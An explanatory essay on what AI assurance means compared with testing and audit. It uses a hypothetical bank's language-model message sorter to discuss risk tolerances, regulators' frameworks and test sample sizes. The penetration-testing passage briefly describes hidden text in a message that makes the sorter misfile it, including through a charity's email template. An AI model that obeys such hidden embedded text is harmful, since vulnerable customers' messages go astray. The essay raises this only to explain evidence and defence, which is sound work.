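# AI assurance and how it differs from testing and audit

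## What assurance is, and how it differs from testing and audit

AI assurance is the work of giving someone good reason to believe that an AI system does what its owner claims, and in particular that a stated risk from the system stays within a stated limit. That person usually did not build or test the system, and may be a board member, a customer or a supervisor. The word came into AI from accountancy and software engineering, where it has somewhat different meanings, and governments have since broadened it further. Financial supervisors, including the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), now treat assurance as a gap in how firms adopt AI, so it helps a bank to know which meaning its supervisor has in mind.

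A hypothetical bank uses a language model to sort customer messages into queues such as cards, mortgages and fraud. Some customers write because they have lost a job or cannot make the next repayment, and their messages must reach specialists who can pause or restructure a loan. These customers seldom use the word "hardship". One mentions that the rent has gone up and asks, in the same sentence, how to move a direct debit. The model sends the message to the payments queue, where it waits nine days for a standard reply. The bank's stated risk is that a hardship message does not go to the specialists, and its tolerance is at most 1 miss in every 1,000 hardship messages.

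### What each kind of work yields

A test gives a count of misses on a chosen set of inputs. Suppose the bank's data team runs the sorter on 2,000 old messages that staff have confirmed as hardship, and it misses one. That is half the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the sorter's true miss rate could still be too high. A sorter that misses 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, would have one miss or none in such a test about 9 times in 100. The test also doesn't show whether last year's messages resemble next month's.

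An auditor checks whether an organisation met set criteria. Suppose the bank's policy requires a test before each release, a sign-off by a named manager, a weekly human check of messages that the sorter left out of the hardship queue, and a log of every message that staff reroute by hand. The auditor examines the records and finds that the weekly check lapsed for two weeks in March but that the bank met the other three requirements. A bank could meet all four with a sorter that misses 5 in 1,000, or fail one and still be comfortably within its tolerance.

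The board wants a conclusion that the miss rate in live use is within the tolerance, backed by reasons that people who did none of the work can rely on. The test count is part of the evidence, and the audit finding probably is too. But someone also has to argue that staff labelled the 2,000 messages correctly, that old messages resemble new ones, and that the model now running is the one the data team tested. Then a person with no stake in the launch has to weigh all the evidence and sign a conclusion, which may well be that the evidence is insufficient.

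Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) draw a similar division in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which covers military command systems built on AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision). Testing generates data about behaviour under stated conditions, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and an authority that typically sits outside the test organisation decides whether to put the system into service. Without evidence, confidence in the claims has no basis, and without claims, testing is unfocused and satisfies a process without informing anyone's judgement. Their main worry is an organisation that has both but lacks a sound argument connecting them, because it appears to have assurance although nobody has examined the inference. The invented bank is in that position, since it has evidence of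 one miss in 2,000 and a stated tolerance of 1 in 1,000 but no sound argument from one to the other.

Audit is harder to separate from assurance than testing is. If the auditor's criteria include the tolerance itself, the auditor has to gather evidence on the live miss rate and conclude whether it is within that tolerance. The audit then provides the assurance the board asked for. Much of the disagreement over terminology comes from audits like this one.

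### The basic terms

In the glossary to its AI adoption guidance, the Australian government defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and a risk control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. The bank's weekly human check and a rule that sends any message containing "can't pay" to the specialists, whatever the model decides, are both controls. The data team was right to leave that rule on during its test, because the tolerance applies to all messages that fail to reach the specialists, whichever component is at fault.

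A claim is the exact sentence that the assurance has to support. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary that three standards bodies maintain for software assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The sorter is safe for vulnerable customers" doesn't meet this definition. "From January to June, for messages written in English in the app, the sorter fails to send at most 1 hardship message in 1,000 to the specialists" comes much closer, but it doesn't specify how sure the bank has to be.

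Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim. The term comes from accounting, and *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, defines it. For the bank, the criteria have to include a definition of a hardship message that settles, for example, whether a request for a payment holiday in order to travel counts. Two honest people who disagree on that will count different numbers of misses in the same inbox.

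Accountants and engineers define evidence slightly differently. Accountants mean the information an assessor uses to reach a conclusion, and they consider separately whether there is enough of it and whether it is of the right quality. The 2,000 messages might be plentiful but still be poor evidence, for instance if branch staff had typed them up in tidy prose. Engineers mean the data that an argument refers to. ISO/IEC/IEEE list test results, inspections, simulations and audits as examples, so to an engineer an audit report is one of the inputs to assurance.

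Financial firms usually divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks, which here means the customer service division that uses the sorter. The second line oversees those risks and challenges the first, and at most banks it includes the risk and compliance departments. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. An outside assessor belongs to none of the three. ISAE 3000 defines internal audit as a function within the organisation that performs both assurance and consulting, so accountants accept that some assurance comes from inside the firm. Independence is a matter of degree, and a supervisor may reasonably put more weight on an outside firm's conclusion than on internal audit's, and very little on the data team's opinion of its own test.

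### One word, several professions

For accountants, an audit is one kind of assurance. The full title of ISAE 3000 refers to assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information", which implies that audits and reviews are assurance engagements too. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner (the accountants' word for the assessor) gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence. The conclusion has to make people other than the responsible party more confident about how the subject measures up against the criteria. Consulting does not qualify, and neither do agreed-upon procedures, in which an accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the results. By that rule, a firm that runs the bank's 2,000 messages and reports the count has not given assurance, even though its work is useful.

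Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also borrow from accounting and end up somewhere else. They separate audit from assurance on three grounds:

- **Object.** An audit looks at the outcomes of an AI system. Assurance looks at the outcomes and at the process that produced them.
- **Timing.** Auditors mostly arrive after deployment, while assurance runs through the whole life of the system.
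- **Purpose.** An audit is the more punitive of the two and determines what is wrong and where the system breaks a norm or a rule. Assurance is more often constructive, and the assessors keep working with the people around the system to reduce its risks.

At the bank, an auditor in this sense would arrive after launch, count the misses and report a breach. Assurance would have started much earlier, when someone first decided what counts as hardship, and would have included interviews with the specialists and a list of improvements. Kim and colleagues have built a working version of such a process and tried it on two real systems.

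Under the international standards, an audit is a type of assurance, one that covers past financial information. Kim and colleagues instead take an accounting audit to be a check of statements and records, and assurance to be an examination of the processes behind them, which does not describe accounting well. Timing and purpose don't clearly separate the two either, because other researchers describe audits that run from design to deployment, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They say they chose the word "assurance" because it suggests an approach that is proactive, aimed at improvement and potentially voluntary. The three distinctions work better as a proposal for how to do assurance than as a description of how people use the terms.

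One part of the proposal also has a drawback, because an assessor who spends months helping the bank repair its sorter ends up judging their own repairs. Accountants keep consulting and assurance separate, and this is a good reason to do so.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reverses the terms, using "audit" for much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. It covers companies that develop the most capable AI systems and leaves aside firms that, like the bank, only deploy what others have built. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Assurance is what the audit provides, and it comes in four levels. The auditors would look at governance, at systems that a company uses only internally and at changes between audits, which is most of what Kim and colleagues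 reserve for assurance.

Governments tend to use "assurance" as a broad term that covers both testing and audit. In Britain this usage dates back at least to December 2021, when the government's data ethics advisers published a roadmap that described assurance as building confidence in something through reliable evidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), lists performance testing alongside bias audits, compliance audits and certification. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), auditing is a possible specialism within a wider assurance profession, and firms that develop or deploy a system can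 assure it themselves. The Australian government has adopted the British definition.

In this sense of the word, the bank's data team was doing assurance as soon as it ran its test and reported the count. Yet the British introduction also says "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and the 2025 roadmap acknowledges that technical standards for AI systems, and for assuring them, are still in development. Taken literally, the two statements imply that much of what the British market sells is advice.

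American usage is close to British usage but stricter. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes AI assurance as the product of informational and evaluative practices. This product can provide justified confidence that a system works in context as claimed. NTIA describes an audit as "an assurance tool" and uses the word only for independent evaluations, whereas in the Australian glossary an audit may be internal.

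MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, has defined assurance in at least two ways. In a comment quoted by NTIA, it called assurance a lifecycle process that provides justified confidence in a system "to operate effectively with acceptable levels of risk". MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout the life of a system, for the benefit of its stakeholders. This later definition adds the management of risk and no longer mentions confidence. Ward and colleagues identified about 50 frameworks and reports before drawing up their own scheme, and found many terms with conflicting or missing definitions, so the inconsistency is not unique to MITRE.

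The shortest definition of assurance comes from engineering, where ISO/IEC/IEEE defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance in this sense is the grounds themselves rather than an activity, so it doesn't require an auditor. A team that holds a sound argument and the evidence for it has assurance, even if nobody outside the team ever reads the file. The second edition, which ISO/IEC/IEEE published in December 2025, leaves out vocabulary for assuring a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis. This gap matters for AI because systems such as the bank's sorter are services of this kind.

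Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, describes assurance as a layer on top of testing. Testers test the system, and an independent practitioner then applies professional judgement to the evidence and issues an opinion that someone else can reasonably rely on. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that accountants settled long ago how to structure such an opinion, but that AI still lacks good criteria. His firm sells this kind of work and trains people for it, which is a reason for some caution about his view of who should do it. The distinction between testing and assurance does not depend on that interest, because producing test results is a different task from drawing a conclusion from them.

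Two further papers show how much the use of these terms varies. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI systems in businesses, uses the term *AI assurance* for a testing strategy, yet it contains one of the better arguments for keeping testing and assurance separate. A system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider has quietly updated the underlying model, so a passed test cannot certify that the system is correct and can only reduce uncertainty about it. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for continuous assurance, gives audit the top-level role that Brown gives assurance. The audit uses evidence from operations to reach a judgement on whether the main claim is acceptable, given the organisation's risk appetite and outside criteria.

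### A definition that a bank could use

People agree about assurance more than their different labels suggest. Almost everyone wants something to judge the system against, relevant evidence, and someone who will rely on the result. The same elements appear in Chinese, which has no settled word for assurance. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all safety is the same"), provisionally uses a term for measuring and evaluating the key claims about an AI system and communicating the result to stakeholders, by means that include tests, audits, certification and argument. In terms that accountants, engineers and civil servants could probably all accept, Zhao argues that we should now ask which claim is at issue, within what system boundary, about which kind of risk and on what evidence, rather than whether a system is safe.

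They would still disagree on three points that matter to the bank. The British government's usage allows the data team to call its own test assurance, but Brown's does not. Kim and colleagues want the assessor to help fix the sorter, which the accountants would call consulting. The accounting standard requires the work to end in a conclusion, while under the umbrella definitions a dashboard of results might be enough.

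From here on, assurance means evidence and a reasoned conclusion that give someone else justified confidence in the claim that a stated risk is within its tolerance. This definition takes the claim and the reasoning from the engineers, and the conclusion and the "someone else" who relies on it from the accountants. It treats testing as an input to assurance rather than part of it, because under the umbrella sense the bank could report its assurance as complete once it had a count, and the board could not tell that nobody had examined the inference from the count to the live inbox. "Audit" keeps its ordinary sense of an examination against set criteria. If those criteria include the tolerance and the auditor reaches a conclusion about it, the audit is also assurance, whatever it is called.

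Assurance also doesn't include managing the risk. When the data team runs 2,000 messages through the sorter, the bank learns about the miss rate, but the rate stays the same until somebody changes the sorter or adds a control. Calling both activities assurance makes it easy to mistake measuring the miss rate for reducing it.

This definition excludes open-ended searches for harms that nobody has named yet, because such a search starts without a claim. MITRE put discovery first, and several of the assessments on the British list are searches of this kind. A bank needs both the search and assurance, and the search comes first because a bank that skipped it might obtain excellent assurance about the wrong risk.

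### Three results that people mistake for assurance

The Australian government defines a benchmark as a public collection of datasets and metrics that serves as a standard point of comparison. Suppose the sorter's vendor advertises 99.5% accuracy on a public set of 10,000 customer messages, of which 50 concern hardship. The sorter could have missed all 50 and still earned that score. Even catching all 50 would be weak evidence that it meets the bank's tolerance, because a sorter that misses 1 in 100 hardship messages, ten times the tolerance, would also catch all 50 about six times in ten. The score comes with no claim about this risk, no evidence from the bank's own customers, and no argument that results on the public dataset would hold for the bank's inbox. Nor has anyone independent concluded whether the sorter meets the tolerance.

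An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much closer in form to assurance. An outside body has examined the bank against a published standard and issued a document that others can rely on. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has a project to develop accreditation for this kind of certification. But the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, so the certificate contains no claim or evidence about how often the sorter misses a hardship message. Brown gives the example of an organisation with excellent governance documents that deploys a biased hiring model, and an audit of the management system would not catch the bias. The certificate could still support one step of the bank's argument, for example that the bank has a working procedure for retesting the sorter after a change.

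In a **penetration test**, the bank pays specialists to attack the system. NTIA describes the AI version, red-teaming, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. Suppose the testers discover that a line of hidden text in a message makes the sorter file it under marketing. The bank should fix this flaw, but finding it doesn't help estimate the miss rate in normal use, because the testers chose inputs that were likely to fail and ordinary customers do not write that way. A clean report would be even weaker evidence about the tolerance, since it would show only that one team found nothing in the days it had. A penetration test also has no limit to compare its findings with.

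It can, however, overturn an existing conclusion. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a mitigation for every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and alters a threshold in the perception system, so a security finding defeats the safety claim. At the bank, this could happen without an attacker. If a debt charity's email template happened to contain the same hidden text, every message the charity forwarded would go to marketing, and one miss in 2,000 old messages would then be weak evidence about the live inbox.

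## Stating the risk and the tolerance

Suppose the sorter's vendor tells the bank's board that "the assistant is safe". Nobody could prove this wrong. If a hardship message went astray, the vendor could reply that one message is not a safety problem, that the customer worded it oddly, or that the bank had changed a setting. To rule out such replies before anyone starts counting, the bank can expand its earlier January-to-June claim:

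> From 1 January to 30 June, version 4.2 of the sorter, with the "can't pay" rule on, sorts the messages that personal customers write in English in the app. At most 1 in 1,000 of those that meet the bank's written definition of hardship fail to reach the specialists by the end of the next working day.

If the miss rate exceeds the limit, the instruction accompanying the claim requires the head of customer service to put staff back on sorting by hand the same day and inform the board.

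| Part | The bank's wording | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A hardship message does not reach the specialists by the end of the next working day | A message that arrives after nine days counts as a success |
| System version | Version 4.2, with the "can't pay" rule on | The bank relies on evidence about a model it no longer runs |
| Use and population | Messages from personal customers, in English, in the app | Someone reuses the sorter for small-business emails and quotes the old figure |
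| Unit of exposure | One hardship message | Thousands of easy messages about cards dilute the misses |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June | The result never expires |
| Limit | At most 1 in 1,000 | Any number of misses can pass as "rare" |
| Action | Staff sort by hand from the same day | The board hears of the breach and nothing changes |

The unit of exposure is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose the app brings in 200,000 messages a month, of which 2,000 concern hardship. A limit of 1 miss per 1,000 hardship messages allows 2 misses a month. A limit of 1 miss per 1,000 messages of any kind sounds the same but allows 200, a tenth of the hardship messages. Airline accident statistics may likewise count flights, departures or flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours, because time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. Messages are easier to count,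 but by that reasoning the bank might do better to count customers, because someone who writes three times before getting through has suffered one long delay.

The period over which misses are counted also matters. Over six months the limit allows 12 misses in 12,000 hardship messages, and all 12 could fall in one week after a faulty update. The sorter would then miss about 1 hardship message in 40 that week, and the bank could still truthfully report meeting its six-month limit. A second limit for each month would prevent this.

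The bank still has to choose a confidence level, say 95%, which determines how many messages it must check. The sorter could satisfy the claim by sending all 200,000 messages to the specialists, who would then take weeks to find the 2,000 that matter. Sending the specialists too many messages is therefore a separate risk that the bank has to state, and it needs its own tolerance.

### Appetite, tolerance and trigger

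Banks use several overlapping terms for the amount of risk they accept. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, tried to standardise them. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) notes that definitions often differ between countries and even within one institution, and drops "risk tolerance" in favour of "risk appetite" and "risk limits". The Australian regulator, APRA, kept "risk tolerance". Its *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019) defines risk appetite as the degree of risk an institution is prepared to accept in pursuit of its objectives, and risk tolerance as the maximum level it is willing to operate within for each material risk, expressed as a limit.

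The bank might state its appetite in one sentence, saying that the board accepts some delay to routine enquiries in return for faster sorting, but very little added harm to customers in financial difficulty. No test could show whether the sorter complies with that statement, but a test can provide evidence of whether it stays within a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Strictly, APRA's definition applies to material risks such as operational risk as a whole, and the sorter's limit is one of the finer limits that a bank may set beneath them. APRA also requires a process for setting tolerances, based on how likely the risk is and how much damage a breach would do, so the bank would need to justify its choice of 1 in 1,000 on those grounds.

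A trigger is the reading at which somebody acts. APRA's *CPG 220 Risk Management* (2018), the guidance that accompanies the standard, allows an institution to use the tolerance itself as a trigger and also to set thresholds around it. An earlier trigger is useful because by the time a bank has proof of a breach, the harm has already happened. The sorter handles about 460 hardship messages a week. Suppose two misses in one week prompt a review, and staff find every miss. A sorter running exactly at the tolerance would trigger a review about one week in 13, and one that misses 5 in 1,000 would do so two weeks in three. The bank would get some false alarms and a fairly quick warning of serious trouble.

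APRA expects an institution that exceeds a risk tolerance to promptly make and carry out a plan to come back within it, and warns that indicators which stay "red" for long periods could point to complacency or a lack of funding. It has since extended the idea to AI, and expects boards to oversee an AI strategy that fits the entity's risk appetite and tolerance settings (APRA, 2026).

### What CPS 230 does and does not limit

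An Australian bank may believe that it already has tolerances for the sorter, because APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) requires tolerance levels for every critical operation. Customer enquiries are on the list of operations that all regulated entities must treat as critical unless they can justify otherwise. For each one the bank must set three levels:

- **Length of disruption.** The longest time for which it would tolerate a disruption, for example four hours without a working inbox.
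- **Data loss.** The most data it would accept losing as a result. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a length of time, typically how far back the business can reconstruct its data. The bank might accept losing the last 15 minutes of messages.
- **Minimum service.** The lowest level of service it would maintain under alternative arrangements during a disruption, such as answering 60% of messages within two days while staff sort by hand.

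The board approves these levels. If a disruption goes beyond them, the bank must notify APRA within 24 hours, and it must give the board a plan to fix the problem.

None of the three levels limits wrong outputs. A sorter that files every tenth hardship message under payments is still running, has lost no data and has not forced the bank onto its alternative arrangements. The bank could meet all three levels for years while its miss rate was a hundred times its own tolerance. It could write an accuracy figure into the minimum service level, but that figure would apply only during a disruption, when staff stand in for the sorter, so it would not limit the sorter's own errors.

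Other parts of CPS 230 cover the misses. APRA requires entities to manage their full range of operational risks, including conduct and technology risk, to set indicators and limits that support their risk appetite, and to test their controls. But it lets the bank choose the limit on wrong outputs.

### Limits with numbers in older industries

Safety regulators have worked with explicit limits for decades. Britain's framework goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other industries.

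*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the three regions that assessors usually define: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For a person's yearly risk of death, the British framework sets the lower limit of the unacceptable region at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the upper limit of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million.

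Under the ALARP test, meeting the upper limit is not enough. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that an operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR has no formula for "gross" and judges each case separately. Its starting point is evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks.

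No law applies this test to the bank's sorter, but the bank can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the sorter misses 20 of 24,000 hardship messages a year, which is within the tolerance. If staff read every message that the sorter almost sent to the specialists, they would catch 15 of the 20, at a cost of $30,000. The bank values the harm from each miss at $500, so the check would prevent $7,500 of harm, a quarter of what it costs. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10, the bank would have to spend up to $75,000 to prevent that harm, so it would have to introduce the check. That factor may be too high for a missed message, which is hardly a high risk in the nuclear sense, but a factor of 5 would also require the check. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

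Aviation ties the limit to the severity of the failure. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits on the average probability of a failure condition:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
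| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours caused by all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion hours.

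The bank could derive its own limit in the same way. Suppose the board decides that at most 24 hardship messages a year may go astray across the bank. The sorter alone would reach that limit if it missed 1 in 1,000 of the 24,000 it handles. But the bank also loses some of these messages in phone transcripts and scanned post. If all three channels get equal shares, the sorter may miss 8 a year, or 1 in 3,000. Starting from the number of people also gives the board a question it can answer, since most directors will have a view on 24 families but not on 0.1%.

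Even in aviation, FAA guidance treats meeting the probability figures as some evidence that a design complies, but that evidence may not be sufficient. A calculation alone is generally too uncertain to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, and US rules also require that no single failure can cause one.

### Thresholds for AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly use a different kind of threshold: they describe a dangerous ability and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it. One threshold in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, with no rate specified. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define measurable risk tiers, mainly in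 terms of what a model can do. The companies choose the tiers and any numbers in them.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish rates. Under its framework of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Of these three documents, only xAI's sets acceptance criteria as failure rates. Even those are limits on test scores. They do not specify how many such requests real users send or how much harm follows from an answer, so they lack the unit of exposure that an aviation limit has.

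These thresholds give a bank little help, because a vendor can stay within all of them and still supply a model that misses 1 hardship message in 50.

### Harms that resist counting

One objection to numerical tolerances is that nobody knows how to count some harms. A customer who writes about a bereavement and gets a cheerful message about savings accounts has been harmed, but it is hard to say how badly or how often this happens. Attackers pose another difficulty. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security decisions, because an intelligent adversary acts deliberately and the threat is hard to estimate numerically. Instead, it makes a qualitative assessment of the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and what an attack could lead to.

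A tolerance can be qualitative. APRA prefers measurable limits where possible but accepts qualitative ones for some risks, provided the wording lets the institution determine when it has exceeded them. The FSB wants limits on risks such as reputation to be measurable, even if only through qualitative assessment. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions of the British framework to quantifiable and unquantifiable risks alike. For the bereaved customer, the bank might rule that no automatic reply to a message about a death may promote a product. Two people who read the same reply would nearly always agree on whether it broke that rule. They would probably disagree on whether it met the rule "replies must be empathetic", so that wording would fail APRA's condition.

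Regulators also replace probabilities with design rules or bans. Emergency evacuations vary too much for the FAA to define scenarios for calculating the failure risk of some evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so difficult to control. Where the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. A bank that does not know how often a suicidal customer will write to it should likewise assume that one will, and decide now what the sorter must do with the message.

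These replies answer most of the objection. Their drawback is that a system can fully comply with a design rule while the harm continues in a form nobody foresaw.

### People hidden by the average

A single rate can also hide a group that fares much worse than everyone else. *The Full Inventory*, an article by Resaro, a firm that sells AI assurance, gives the example of a chatbot that very rarely uses offensive slurs and so looks safe if testers focus on averages. Suppose 600 of the 24,000 hardship messages the bank receives in the year come from customers who write through a translation app. The sorter misses 12 of these and 8 of the other 23,400. Its overall miss rate is 20 in 24,000, which is within the tolerance, but the rate for customers who use the translation app is 1 in 50, twenty times the limit.

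Nuclear regulators deal with this by assessing the risk to specific hypothetical people. HSE defines a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, and constructs several where exposure differs. For people outside a nuclear site, examples include a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who regularly eats a large amount of the most affected local food, and someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accident. If the plant keeps the risk low enough for them, it should also be low enough for other people nearby.

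The bank's equivalent might be a customer with little English who writes once, never mentions money directly and does not follow up. The bank could set a separate limit for such customers, and should name the groups before it sees the results, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose groups that pass. However, small groups are difficult to measure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow less than one miss a year among the 600 messages from the translation app. A control, such as sending every translated message to a person, may protect these customers better than a limit.

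### Who should set the tolerance

The bank saves money when the sorter replaces staff, but a customer whose message the sorter misses pays the late fees, so the two are unlikely to agree on how many misses are tolerable. Yet under CPS 220 the board sets the risk appetite and approves the statement that contains the tolerances. APRA tells the board to consider the interests of depositors and policyholders, but people who write about hardship are mostly borrowers. The FSB refers to customers more broadly, which fits this case better, though the board still makes the decision.

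A public body could set the limit instead, as aviation regulators do. Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and HSE has sometimes acted on public opinion directly. British regulations from 1998 ban people under 18 from certain work with lead, such as smelting, and HSE cites continuing public concern, confirmed in consultation, as a reason. APRA can set tolerance levels for an entity or a class of entities where it identifies a heightened risk or a material weakness. But those levels concern disruption to critical operations, so the power does not obviously extend to a sorter that runs without interruption but missorts messages.

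There are also reasons to let the firm set the limit. A regulator knows less than the bank about the bank's messages, and a single limit would suit some systems badly. ONR adds that a regulator that sets design rules takes some of the responsibility for safety away from the operator. ONR's point is a better argument against prescribing how the sorter works than against capping the harm it may do. A public body could set a ceiling on missed hardship messages and let each bank choose a stricter limit and how to meet it.

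Without such a ceiling, the bank can still ask debt charities and customers who have been through hardship what they would accept, then publish the limit it chooses and the reasons for it. An assessor could then check both whether the bank had justified the limit and whether the sorter met it.

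## What test results can show about a tolerance

The bank's data team ran the sorter on 2,000 confirmed hardship messages and found one miss. A sorter with a miss rate right at the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000 would do at least that well about 41 times in 100, so the result gives the board little reason to think that this one is inside the limit. At 95% confidence, the team could claim only that the miss rate is below about 2.4 in 1,000. To support a claim that the sorter meets the limit, the team needs a bigger test, and it can calculate how much bigger before it starts.

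### How many messages without a miss

Suppose the sorter misses a share *p* of hardship messages. Any one message then gets through to the specialists with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* messages all get through with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The bank wants a test that a sorter at the limit would probably fail. If *c* is the confidence it wants, the chance that such a sorter passes can be at most 1 − *c*:

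(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of messages:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the bank needs 2,995 hardship messages without a miss. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. At 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. Raising the confidence to 99% at the bank's limit takes 4,603 messages, only about 50% more.

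A test that allows no misses also fails many good sorters. A sorter that misses 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. The bank can reduce this problem by allowing one or two misses in a longer test. To find the length, the team adds the probability of exactly one miss (and of exactly two, if two are allowed) to the left side of the inequality and tries values of *n* until the total falls to 5%.

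| Misses allowed | Hardship messages needed | Chance of passing if the sorter misses 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 39% |

A sorter with half the permitted miss rate will usually fail all of these tests (last column), because a few thousand messages can't reliably distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

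The team has to choose the row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for no misses, finds one, and then extends the test to 4,740 messages to try to pass under the second row. A sorter exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage procedure about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

### What 95% confidence means

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that 95% confidence, in the usual statistical sense, means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. A pass therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the sorter is within its limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the sorters tested were bad.

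Suppose that 90 of every 100 sorters on the market miss 1.1 in 1,000 messages, just over the limit, and the other 10 miss 1 in 10,000. About 3 of the 90 and 7 of the 10 would pass a test of 2,995 messages. Nearly a third of the sorters that passed would therefore be over the limit, and although they would exceed it only slightly, the claim that they were within it would be false.

The Bayesian alternative gives the board the probability that the miss rate is within the tolerance, which is probably what it wanted to know. The assessor uses evidence from before the test to assign a probability to each possible miss rate, then updates these probabilities as results come in. The board then has to accept the assessor's starting probabilities, and two competent assessors may choose different ones.

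The test gives evidence about the sorter's underlying miss rate, while the bank's claim is about the messages the sorter actually misses between January and June. A sorter with an underlying rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would miss 12 of 12,000 messages on average, but it would miss more than 12 about 42% of the time. If the board wants to be fairly sure of meeting the limit in every half-year, it needs a sorter whose underlying rate is well below the limit.

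### Finding the hardship messages

The formula gives the number of hardship messages needed, and testers first have to find them among all the others. If 2% of a bank's messages show hardship, a random sample has to contain about 150,000 messages to yield 2,995 that do. At the invented bank the share is 1%, so the sample has to contain about 300,000 messages, or a month and a half of the app's traffic.

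The sorter takes a tenth of a second per message, so it can process 300,000 messages in a little over eight hours. But if staff need 30 seconds to read and label each message, labelling them all will take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require ten times as much labelling. The bank receives 24,000 hardship messages a year, so it would also need about 15 months to collect enough of them.

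The team could save time by labelling mainly the messages the sorter almost sent to the specialists. It would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and would learn very little about the sorter's high-confidence misses.

### Messages that pass or fail together

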